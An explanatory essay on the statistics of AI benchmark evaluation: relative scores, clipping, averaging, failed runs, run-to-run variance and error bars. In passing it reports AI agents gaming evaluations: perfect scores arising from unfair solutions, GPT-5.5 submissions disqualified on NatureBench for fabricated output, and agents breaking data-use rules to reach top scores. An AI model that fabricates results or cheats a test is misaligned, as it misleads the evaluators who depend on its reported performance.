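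A perfect raw score converts to infinity because its distance from perfection is zero. On a task of working out what a pronoun refers to, *AIRA_2* reports an infinite average for its agent over four runs, although the average accuracy was 99.5%. It adds that perfect scores on these tasks usually come from unfair solutions, so the most suspect runs can dominate the average.

Even when no candidate gets a perfect score, the conversion magnifies noise near the top of the scale. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the baseline's accuracy is 90% and the reference's is 99.9%. A candidate that gets one question wrong has a relative score of 100%, and one that gets two wrong has a relative score of 85%. If the relative score were calculated from plain accuracy, the second mistake would lower it by only one percentage point. An evaluator who uses this conversion therefore needs a large test with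 very few faulty questions.

The conversion also requires a known perfect score, and nobody knows the perfect score for language-model loss because text is never entirely predictable. Loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). A reduction of 0.1 therefore multiplies the typical probability by about 1.1, whatever the starting point. Since the loss is already logarithmic, plain differences are normally the best choice.

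*MLS-Bench* uses another curved scale, on which the floor counts as 0 and the best possible score, where one exists, as 1:

score = ((x − floor) / (best possible − floor))^γ

The exponent γ is the value that gives the reference a score of 0.5. In the invented example, with 60 as the floor and 100 as the best possible score, γ is 0.5. The candidate's 62 then scores √(2/40), or 0.22, which is 45% of the reference's 0.5. But if the floor is 90 and the reference 99, γ is about 6.6, and a candidate at 95 scores only 0.01, or 2% of the reference's score, even though it covers 56% of the gap between the floor and the reference. MLS-Bench scores can therefore rank agents on a task, but they are not shares of a human gain.

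### Time to the same result

An evaluator can avoid choosing a scale for the raw score by measuring how long two methods take to reach the same score, as speedruns already do. If one method reaches 62 points in four hours and the other in eight, the first is twice as fast, whether the score is plotted as accuracy, error or a logarithm.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applied it to people who work with AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 8/4.4, or about 1.8 times.

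Participants in the pilot did not have to give up AI and could not choose the task, which avoids two problems in an earlier METR study of software developers. METR (2026) concluded in February that the earlier study was probably missing data on the most active users of AI. It attributed this mainly to developers expecting more help from AI than before, and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers also said that they chose different tasks when they could use AI agents.

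The ratio of 1.8 compares one model with another, so it does not measure how much either helps compared with working unaided. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured outcome, which research often lacks. METR published the result as an unpolished note that had received less review than its full research posts. Because the pilot counted active human hours, the ratio may differ from the saving in total elapsed time or computing cost.

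The ratio can also depend on the target. Progress on an optimization task usually slows as the easy improvements run out, so the result that Opus 4.6 users reached after four hours might give a different speed-up from the one they reached after eight. Slow progress also makes the estimate less precise, because an error in the target score shifts the estimated time by that error divided by the rate of progress. A 1-point error shifts the time by half an hour if participants are gaining 2 points an hour when they reach the target, but by four hours if they are gaining a quarter of a point an hour.

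## Clipping, failed runs and averaging over tasks

Most benchmarks contain many tasks, so evaluators have to combine the relative scores into one. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks and gets relative scores of −0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5. The mean is 0.66. If the evaluator first clips the scores, raising anything below 0 to 0 and lowering anything above 1 to 1, the mean falls to 0.44. The median, or middle score, is 0.2. The evaluator could therefore report that the same agent achieved 66%, 44% or 20% of the reference method's gain.

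### What clipping hides

Evaluators usually cap scores to stop one extreme task from dominating the average. In this example, the other four tasks average only 0.2, and including the score of 2.5 more than triples that average. A floor at 0 removes negative scores, which are awkward to explain to readers ("the agent recovered −40% of the human gain"). It also lets evaluators assign 0 to a run that crashed and has no raw score.

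Clipping relative scores at zero hides cases where the agent made the method worse. With a baseline of 60 and a reference of 70, a relative score of −0.4 means that the agent turned a method that scores 60 into one that scores 56. After clipping, this agent gets the same score as one that left the baseline alone. That is reasonable if a team will test the new method and can go back to the baseline, because a bad result then wastes only the effort of testing, but not if the agent's changes go straight into use.

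Capping scores at 1 hides results that surpass the reference. With a cap, the best AI score on RE-Bench would have been 1.00 instead of 1.13, and any later progress would not have shown in the score.

### How clipping biases an average

Clipping also changes the average of noisy results, even when the true score is within the limits. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, so its true relative score is 0, and the measured score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Half of the measurements are negative, and the floor turns them into 0. The other half are positive and average about 0.8s. The overall average is therefore half of 0.8s, or about 0.4s. The exact value comes from an integral over the positive half of the normal distribution:

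average after clipping = ∫₀^∞ x · (1 / (s√(2π))) · e^(−x²/2s²) dx = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4s

In the invented example, with three runs each of the candidate and the baseline, the difference between the two averages has an error of 1.2 points. Dividing this by the 10-point gap gives an s of about 0.12, so a useless method scores about 5% on average.

Testing on more tasks does not remove this bias. If a useless agent attempts 50 such tasks, its average after clipping is still about 5%, but the standard error of that average is only about 1 percentage point, so the result looks like a small, well-established improvement. More runs per task reduce the bias because they reduce s. With 12 runs per method instead of three, the useless agent's average falls to about 2.4%.

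The cap biases scores in the opposite direction. A candidate exactly as good as the reference has a true score of 1, but the cap lowers every measurement above 1 to 1 and leaves those below it unchanged. With the same s of 0.12, the candidate's average score is about 95%. Clipping makes little difference away from the two limits, where a true score of 20% averages 20.2%. Clipping therefore makes good and bad methods look more alike. The true difference between the 20% candidate and a useless one is 20 percentage points, but after clipping the average difference is about 15.

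Wider limits avoid most of the bias while still limiting the influence of extreme tasks. With a floor at −1 and a cap at 2, the five-task mean is 0.56, and noise of 0.12 almost never pushes a useless method's score down to the floor.

### Clipping each run or the average

Suppose three runs of a candidate that is no better than the baseline score 57, 60 and 63, and the evaluator knows that the baseline score is 60 and the reference score is 70. The relative scores are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, which average 0. Clipping that average at 0 leaves it unchanged, but clipping each run's score first gives 0, 0 and 0.3, which average 0.1.

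Clipping each run's score at zero before averaging creates an upward bias that extra runs do not reduce. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.15 on the relative scale, a candidate that only matches the baseline scores about 6% on average, however many runs the evaluator makes. If the evaluator averages the runs first and then clips, the bias falls to 2% with nine runs and keeps falling with more.

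Clipping each run also favors erratic methods. A steady method that scores 0.2 in all three runs averages 0.2. An erratic one that scores −0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 averages 0, but clipping each run at 0 raises its average to 0.27, which puts it ahead of the steady method. Evaluators should average a task's runs before applying any limits.

### Tasks with a tiny reference gap

A small gain can produce an extreme relative score when the baseline and reference are close. If the baseline is 60 and the reference is 61, a candidate at 62.5 has a relative score of 2.5. If the reference is 70 instead, a candidate at 62 has a relative score of only 0.2, although its gain is just half a point smaller.

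Noise on such a task can also dominate an average. If the 1-point task is one of five, an error of 1.2 points in the candidate's gain moves the five-task mean by 0.24, which is more than the score of the 62-point candidate. With three runs each of the baseline and the reference, the measured gap between them on the 1-point task would also have the wrong sign about one time in five.

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues reported two clear cases from DeepMind's Atari program. In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257 and the human 17,298, only 6% more. The program scored 42,684, so its human-normalized score was 2,539%. In Boxing, random play scored 0.1, the human 4.3 and the program 71.8, which gives 1,707%. These two games and Breakout, at 1,327%, contribute nearly half of the program's total human-normalized score over all 49 games. Removing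 the three lowers its mean score from about 241% to 135%.

Evaluators can prevent this by leaving out tasks whose gap is too small to measure reliably, provided they decide before seeing any candidate's results. If all the tasks use the same units, evaluators can instead divide the total gain by the total gap, which weights each task in proportion to its gap. Suppose the 2.5 in the five-task example comes from a 1-point gap and the other four gaps are 10 points each. The gains are then −4, 1, 2, 9 and 2.5 points, and the pooled score is 10.5/41, or 26%.

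### Mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap

A few games dominated the mean, so Atari researchers often reported the median as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) argued that both were poor summaries, especially with only a few runs per game, and recommended the interquartile mean and the optimality gap instead. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, usually 1, with scores above the target counted as no shortfall.

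The table shows these summaries for the five-task agent, a steadier agent that scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 on the same tasks, and DeepMind's program.

| Summary | First agent | Steadier agent | Atari program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66% | 46% | 241% |
| Mean after clipping to [0, 1] | 44% | 46% | 72% |
| Median | 20% | 50% | 93% |
| Interquartile mean | 40% | 47% | 102% |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 64% | 54% | 28% |

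The first agent has the higher mean but does worse on every other measure. The mean is the right choice if the same relative score is equally valuable on every task, so that a huge success on one can make up for failures on others. That assumption is hard to defend when the huge success comes from a tiny gap between the baseline and the reference.

The median is robust to extreme scores, but it doesn't depend on the exact values of most scores. The first agent's scores of 0.9 and 2.5 could both fall to 0.2 without changing its median. The program's median would still be 93% if it had scored nothing on all 24 games below the median.

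The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It works best with many scores, but for each of the two invented agents it depends on only three. The table applies it to one score per task, whereas Agarwal and colleagues pool the individual runs from all tasks before discarding the extremes. This can discard every run from a task on which an agent always does badly, leaving that task out of the summary.

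The optimality gap has no floor, so it counts scores below the baseline in full. For the first agent, the gap is 64%, whereas subtracting the clipped mean from 100% would give 56%. However, like any measure that caps scores at 1, it is biased. If s is 0.12, a method that truly equals the reference on every task would have an optimality gap of about 5%.

Some benchmarks average over the cases within each task before averaging over tasks. *NatureBench*, for example, has 333 test cases across 90 tasks, with up to 19 in one task. A case in the largest task therefore counts for a nineteenth as much as the only case in a single-case task. This keeps tasks with many cases from dominating the overall score, but one extreme case can still dominate its own task's score.

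### Failed and disqualified runs

Suppose one agent scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three tasks and crashes on two others, while a second agent scores 0.35 on all five. If the evaluator leaves out the crashes, the first agent leads 0.5 to 0.35. If crashes count as 0, the first agent's average falls to 0.3, below the second agent's. If they count as −1, it falls to −0.1.

Leaving failed runs out of the average is usually the worst option, because agents tend to fail on the hardest tasks. Agents' averages then cover different sets of tasks, and an agent can improve its score by giving up on hard tasks. Counting a failure as 0, the baseline's score, makes sense if the user would keep the baseline after a crash. Counting it as −1 treats the failure as a loss as large as the reference method's gain over the baseline, which needs some justification.

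*NatureBench* also gives failed runs −1, but on a scale where 0 means matching the published result, so a failed run scored 0 would count as a success. For a measure such as accuracy, −1 is a severe penalty because it is equivalent to a raw score of zero. For a measure of error, it is equivalent to twice the published error, which an honest but poor attempt can easily exceed. An agent whose error is three times the published one gets −2, a lower score than it would have received for crashing.

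The benchmark's averages show this effect. Ten of the 12 agents had at least one task without a valid score, and all ten have a better mean when these tasks count as −1 than when *NatureBench* leaves them out. The mean for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is −2.81 with the failures and −3.14 without them. The penalty raises its mean because a few of its valid scores are far below −1.

The median moves the other way, and the model in first place changes. GPT-5.5 has no valid score on 14 of the 90 tasks. On 13 of these, a separate model that checks for shortcuts, such as fabricated output, disqualified its submission. If failures count as −1, GPT-5.5's median is −0.055, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no failures, leads with −0.007. If the 14 tasks are left out, GPT-5.5 leads with +0.001. Leaving out failed tasks also moves Gemini 3.5 Flash from fifth place to third.

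An evaluator who counts successes doesn't have to choose a penalty, but still has to choose the denominator. GPT-5.5 matched or beat the published result on 40 tasks. That is 44% of all 90 tasks, behind Opus 4.7's 48%, but 53% of the 76 tasks on which GPT-5.5 had a valid score. The 44% is the fairer figure, since GPT-5.5 was responsible for the disqualified submissions.

How a failed run is scored should depend on why it failed. If a machine breaks down, the evaluator should repeat the run. If the agent's code crashes or the agent runs out of time, the failure is part of the agent's performance and belongs in the average. Runs in which the agent cheats also belong in the average, but the evaluator should count them separately as well, because fabricating results is a different problem from being unable to finish.

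### Scores of 100% in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Clipping can matter even when an evaluator never averages the scores directly. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting a statistical model to benchmark results. It recently switched to a Bayesian method, which represents each estimate as a range of plausible values. One reason for the switch, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. On 17 November, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index depends on how perfect benchmark scores are clipped.

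The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how such a problem can arise:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, and it approaches 100% as C increases but never reaches it. Epoch AI models the noise with a beta distribution, which also excludes scores of exactly 0 and 1. Before fitting, Epoch therefore replaces scores below 0.001 with 0.001 and scores above 0.999 with 0.999.

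The choice of 0.999 is a convention, and 0.99 or 0.9999 would also make the calculation possible. To see how much it can matter, suppose that a perfect score on one benchmark is the only evidence about a model. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.21. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for a model expected to score 50%, the capability that best fits a perfect score depends on the limit as follows:

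| A score of 100% counts as | Best-fitting capability |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty |
| 0.999 | 21 points above |
| 0.9999 | 23 points above |

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, such as WeirdML, the same three limits give 45, 55 and 61 points.

The effect on the published index should be smaller, because each model's estimate also depends on its other scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. But a shift of a few points could still change the order at the top of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for the leading model, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

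Changing the clipping limit can also change the estimates for models without perfect scores. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A different limit can therefore change a benchmark's estimated slope or difficulty, which affects the estimate for every model tested on that benchmark.

A nearly perfect score gives little information about how far a model's capability exceeds the benchmark, because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, a wide range of capabilities produces similar scores near 0% and 100%. A simplified model in *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where a score of 50% determines an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. The post includes a warning not to rely on its exact curves.

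A fixed limit ignores the number of questions. A model that answers all of 50 questions correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy as low as 94%, compared with 99.7% for one that answers all of 1,000 correctly. A limit of 0.999 treats the two results as identical. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses each model's highest score across settings such as the amount of reasoning. This makes scores near the limit more common.

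Epoch AI does not appear to have replied publicly to Tim H. It could usefully do so by refitting the index with several limits and publishing each model's range of results. This would show whether the order of the leading models depends partly on the limit of 0.999, which was chosen for mathematical convenience.

### How to report the results

Evaluators should first publish the unclipped relative score for each task, with the raw scores and the number of failed runs, and then give a clipped summary. They should choose the clipping limits, the type of average and the treatment of failures before they see the results. For the agent at the start of this section, a good report would read: "Relative scores on the five tasks were −0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5, with no failed runs. The mean after clipping each task to between 0 and 1 was 0.44."

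## Measuring how much results vary from run to run

The invented example assumes that runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In a real evaluation, the evaluator has to measure that figure and find out where the variation comes from. If most of it comes from testing, the evaluator can reduce it with little extra work by testing the same product again, but if most of it comes from training, only new runs will help.

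### Where the variation comes from

To isolate one source of variation, an evaluator repeats the step that it affects and keeps everything else the same.

| Source | Keep the same | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | Code, data, settings, hardware | Training, with a new seed each time |
| GPU arithmetic | Everything, including the seed | Training or testing |
| Sampling of answers | Trained model and questions | The test |
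| Choice of questions | Trained model | The test, with new questions of the same kind |
| An agent's choices | Task, model, tools, time limit | The agent's whole attempt |

**Seeds.** Using separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order lets researchers vary one at a time, but the result may be hard to interpret. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, notes that earlier studies disagree about which of the two matters more. One of those studies found that changing a single bit in the starting weights changes a model's predictions as much as using a new seed does. Jordan reproduced this finding, although it depends on how long training lasts.

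**GPU arithmetic.** A graphics processor rounds every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the consequences on 500 software bugs. They combined three models with two agent programs and ran each combination ten times at its usual sampling temperature and ten times at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token. Temperature 0 never reduced the standard deviation, and it lowered one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who uses temperature 0 to remove randomness may therefore measure a worse agent with no less noise.

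A change of hardware can also shift the average. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on five computing clusters and saw differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. With five averages of ten runs each, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 4 points by chance, so the hardware may account for only part of the 8-point difference.

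**Sampling of answers.** Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each without retraining them, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because a score based on 30 independently sampled answers cannot have a true standard deviation above about 9 points. In their main results, which use ten runs per model, most standard deviations on AIME'24 are between 3 and 7 points. That is still enough to make a model look improved when it isn't. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15%, but the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the model they started from.

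Later studies support the recommendation to repeat tests, but the noise is smaller on larger tests. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points on 500 tasks. The number of questions explains most of the difference, since a standard deviation of 5 points on 30 questions corresponds to about 1.2 points on 500. *ReasonBENCH* extends repeated testing to ten reasoning strategies on six benchmarks and measures variation in cost as well as quality.

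**Choice of questions.** Repeating a test on the same questions cannot show how much the score would change with different questions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model solved all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the typical model, unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14%.

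Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that sampling answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. The two findings are compatible because Wang compares pairs of models on the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. Relative scores also depend on differences, so Wang's result is more relevant if the baseline, reference and candidate are all scored on the same questions.

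Small differences early in a long task can lead an agent to very different results. In one case from Bjarnason and colleagues, two attempts to fix the same bug began with the same 93 tokens. The first attempt then continued "Let me search", searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place. The second continued "Let me check", searched the whole directory and succeeded.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent software and model. The typical standard deviation of the programs' AUROC between runs was 0.0107. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, and the limited number of test flights added noise of about 0.0005. Together these explain less than 1% of the variance. The rest comes from the agents' choices, or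 from unrecorded changes at the companies that host the models.

### Splitting the variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Variances from independent sources add up, which standard deviations do not, so the total splits into two parts:

total variance = product variance + evaluation variance

The product variance comes from true differences between the products of separate runs, such as trained models or an agent's finished programs. The evaluation variance is the noise from measuring one product again. Both can be estimated in four steps:

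1. Run the method several times with different seeds and keep every product.
2. Evaluate each product at least twice.
3. Calculate the variance of each product's results and average these variances. This is the evaluation variance.
4. Calculate the variance of the products' average scores, then subtract the evaluation variance divided by the number of evaluations per product. This is the product variance.

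The subtraction in step 4 is necessary because each product's average still contains some evaluation noise. Suppose four runs of the invented candidate give these results:

| Run | First evaluation | Second evaluation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 | 61.3 | 60.40 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 61.55 |
| 3 | 63.1 | 61.8 | 62.45 |
| 4 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 63.60 |

The variances within the four pairs average 0.79, so evaluation noise has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The variance of the four pair averages is 1.84. Subtracting half of 0.79 leaves 1.45, so the products differ with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Adding 0.79 and 1.45 and taking the square root gives the same total standard deviation as before, about 1.5 points.

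With n runs and m evaluations of each product, the standard error of the overall average is:

standard error = √(product variance / n + evaluation variance / (n × m))

Extra evaluations shrink only the second term, while extra runs shrink both. With standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.9 points, the results are:

| Runs | Evaluations of each product | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.23 |
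| 1 | Unlimited | 1.20 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.47 |

Ten evaluations of one product can easily create false confidence. Their average has a standard error of 0.9/√10, or 0.28 points, as a measure of that product, but 1.23 points, more than four times as much, as a measure of the method.

Repeated evaluation is still worthwhile when runs are expensive. If a run costs C times as much as an evaluation, the most economical number of evaluations per product is √C times the ratio of the evaluation standard deviation to the product standard deviation. In the example, C is 100 and the ratio is 0.75, which gives 7.5, so seven or eight evaluations. Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule for how often to repeat each test problem when new problems are expensive to write.

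### Lucky products and lucky questions

The procedure can mislead when the test has no randomness. A trained image classifier gives the same answers whenever it runs on the same pictures, so the measured evaluation noise is zero and every difference between two trained classifiers looks real. Jordan showed that most of these differences can be luck. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs. He then split the test pictures in half. The quarter of the classifiers that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

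Jordan estimated that the variance in true quality was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. The evaluator should therefore use different questions for the second evaluation to find out whether some products are really better. Jordan's result applies to models trained until they stop improving. Much shorter training, unstable training, and test data unlike the training data all produced real differences in quality.

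### Two measurements from agent benchmarks

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, applied this kind of split to agents that speed up scientific programs. The score on each of the 32 tasks is the percentage of the original running time that the agent saves, and the total is the average. They took the 96 programs that GPT-6 Astra had produced in three rounds and tested each one twice more. The total had a standard deviation of 1.45 points when they retested the same programs and 2.48 points between independent rounds. Squaring these gives variances of 2.1 and 6.2, so evaluation noise accounts for about a third of the variance between rounds, and the agent's work varies with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The estimate of a third is very imprecise, however, because there were only three rounds. Its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 3.30, which covers almost every possible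 value, since a true share cannot exceed 1.

For another model, Hy4-Preview, the figures were 1.57 and 4.42 points, so the evaluation share was about an eighth. Part of the evaluation noise comes from timing, since a typical program's speedup varied by about 3%. The rest comes from correctness checks, because ten of the 173 programs from the two models passed one retest and failed the other. A program that saves 64% of the running time adds 2 points to the total when it passes and nothing when it fails.

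An agent's overall score can be stable from run to run even when its results on individual tasks vary a lot. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent built on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test points (16 tasks, each with two simulated users). The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. It passed the automatic checks every time on 15 points and failed them every time on one, but its results on the other 16 were mixed. These checks make up one-sixth of the quality score but accounted for 60.5% of its variance.

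The results on individual test points also estimate the noise better than five totals do. If an agent passes a point in a share p of R repeats, the estimated variance for that point is p(1 − p) × R/(R − 1). The sum of these variances over all N points, divided by N², is the variance of the pass rate. The counts that Podivilov and colleagues report give a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points for the pass rate, or about two of the 32 test points.

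This calculation assumes that success on one test example does not affect the chance of success on another. That is reasonable for separate attempts by the same model, but it can fail when a new model is trained for each repeat, because a good model does better on every example. For fully trained classifiers, Jordan's version of this calculation predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. For classifiers trained for only four passes through the data, it predicted 0.22 points, but the actual figure was 0.56.

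### How few runs mislead

If scores follow a normal distribution, the relative uncertainty in a measured standard deviation s depends only on the number of runs, n. The limits of the 95% interval are s × √((n − 1)/χ²), where χ² takes the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Runs | 95% interval as a multiple of s | If s is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
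| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.8 to 9.4 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| 52 | 0.84 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, so three runs that happen to agree are weak evidence that a method is stable. The same caution applies to *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which calls its evaluations of computer-using agents stable because five runs of GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8 ± 1.8%. If the 1.8 is a standard deviation, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.2 points.

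Hochlehnert and colleagues tested ten closely related models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with only three runs each. All ten scored between 84% and 88%, but their measured standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points. Chance would produce about the same 19-fold range if every model had a true standard deviation of 1 point. On AIME'24, where each model had ten runs, the highest standard deviation was only 2.3 times the lowest.

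Estimates from three runs can even be inconsistent with each other. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, reports a standard deviation of 0.70 points between complete runs of the model KIMI 2.6. When an AI judge scored the same recorded runs three times, the standard deviation was 0.79 points. Complete runs include the judge's noise, so their true standard deviation should be at least as large as the judge's alone, if the two experiments used the same setup. Applying step 4 to such figures gives a negative product variance. Researchers usually report this as zero, but that does not show that the products are identical.

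An earlier version of Accelerate Bench ran eight agents for three rounds each. The agents' totals had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, and their scores on single tasks had average standard deviations of 6.9 to 13.2 points. If the tasks vary independently, averaging over 32 of them divides the noise by √32, or 5.7, so the totals should have standard deviations of about 1.2 to 2.3 points. The observed range is wider, but three rounds per agent are too few to show that some agents are much more consistent than others.

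Averages of a few runs are unreliable too. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 may differ. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

### Reusing a noise estimate

Measuring the spread takes many runs, so evaluators often measure it once for the baseline and use the same figure for the candidate. This is reasonable when the candidate is a small change to the baseline and uses the same test, training length and hardware. In the flight-delay experiment, standard deviations ranged only from 0.0096 to 0.0125 across six pairings of three agent programs with two models, which gives some support for the practice. Bjarnason and colleagues' 12 estimates varied more, from 0.7 to 1.8 points, but each came from only ten runs, so chance could easily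 produce that range.

The spread can also change with the average score. Wang finds that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference between two models is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. With 500 questions, this is 2.2 points at 60% or 62% accuracy but only 1.0 point at 95%. A 2-point rise in the average score therefore has little effect on the noise, but a baseline's noise estimate would be too large for a candidate with a near-perfect score.

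Changing the training length or the model can have a larger effect. In Jordan's experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.56 points after four passes through the training data to 0.15 after 64. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that modify web applications, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for two older Claude models. Each figure comes from only three runs, and the standard deviations of two equally noisy models would differ sixfold about one time in 20. Since Fable 5 was the most stable of several models, the difference may be partly chance.

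A new method can also introduce rare failures. Suppose a candidate usually scores 62 with a standard deviation of 1.5, but one run in ten fails and scores about 10 points lower. Its true standard deviation is then about 3.4 points, and eight runs would include no failures 43% of the time. Rare high scores also raise the standard deviation. In the experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. Including the rule-breaking runs raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133.

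A good compromise is to run the baseline, reference and candidate three times each and, if their spreads look similar, average the three variances. The square root of that average estimates the standard deviation as precisely as seven runs of one method would, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 2.2 times the measured value. If one method has a much larger spread than the others, or a single very low score, it needs more runs and its own estimate.

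## Putting an error bar on a relative score

The relative score R is a ratio of two differences, and the baseline average appears in both, so its error bar should include the baseline's noise as well as the candidate's. With three runs each of the baseline, reference and candidate, the invented averages of 60, 70 and 62 each have a standard error of 1.5/√3, or 0.87 points. An evaluator who considers only the candidate's error divides 0.87 by the 10-point gap between baseline and reference, and reports a relative score of 20% with a 95% interval of 3% to 37%. This interval is too narrow, and because it excludes zero, it makes the candidate appear to have beaten the baseline.

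### Combining the three errors

Write x, b and r for the candidate, baseline and reference averages. A small error in one of them changes R by roughly that error times the derivative of R. The derivatives for the baseline and the reference are −(1 − R) / (r − b) and −R / (r − b), as before, and the derivative for the candidate is 1 / (r − b). If the averages come from independent runs, the variance of R is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its derivative:

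Var(R) ≈ [Var(x) + (1 − R)² Var(b) + R² Var(r)] / (r − b)²

In the invented example, each average has a variance of 1.5²/3, or 0.75. The expression in square brackets is 0.75 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.04), or 1.26, so the standard error of R is √1.26 / 10, or about 0.11. The approximate 95% interval includes zero, running from −2% to 42%.

Statisticians call this the delta method. *Conducting the non-inferiority test for the means with unknown coefficient of variation* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for clinical trials that starts from the variances of the numerator and denominator and subtracts a term for their covariance. In a relative score the covariance equals Var(b), because an error in the baseline shifts both differences by the same amount.

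If an evaluator treats the reference gap as exact, the shared baseline makes the interval slightly too wide for relative scores between 0 and 1, assuming the three averages are equally noisy. In the example, the standard error would be 0.12 instead of 0.11. For scores above 1, the interval is too narrow, which Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, warns is often the result of ignoring the denominator's noise. At R = 2, the standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.7.

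Extra runs are most useful for the candidate, which has a weight of 1, compared with 0.64 for the baseline and 0.04 for the reference. Three more runs of the candidate reduce the standard error from 11.2 to 9.4 percentage points, while three more of the baseline reduce it to 10.1. Three more runs of the reference reduce it by less than 0.1 points. For the relative score of 15% that Owen and Bye report, the weights would be 1, 0.72 and 0.02, so noise in the baseline matters far more than noise in the human reference method.

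If all three methods are equally noisy, the best way to divide a fixed number of runs among candidate, baseline and reference is in the proportions 1 : (1 − R) : R. With nine runs and an R of about 0.2, that means four runs of the candidate, four of the baseline and one of the reference, which gives a standard error of 10.1 points instead of 11.2. But the reference's spread can't be estimated from a single run, so this split makes sense only when the gap is obviously large.

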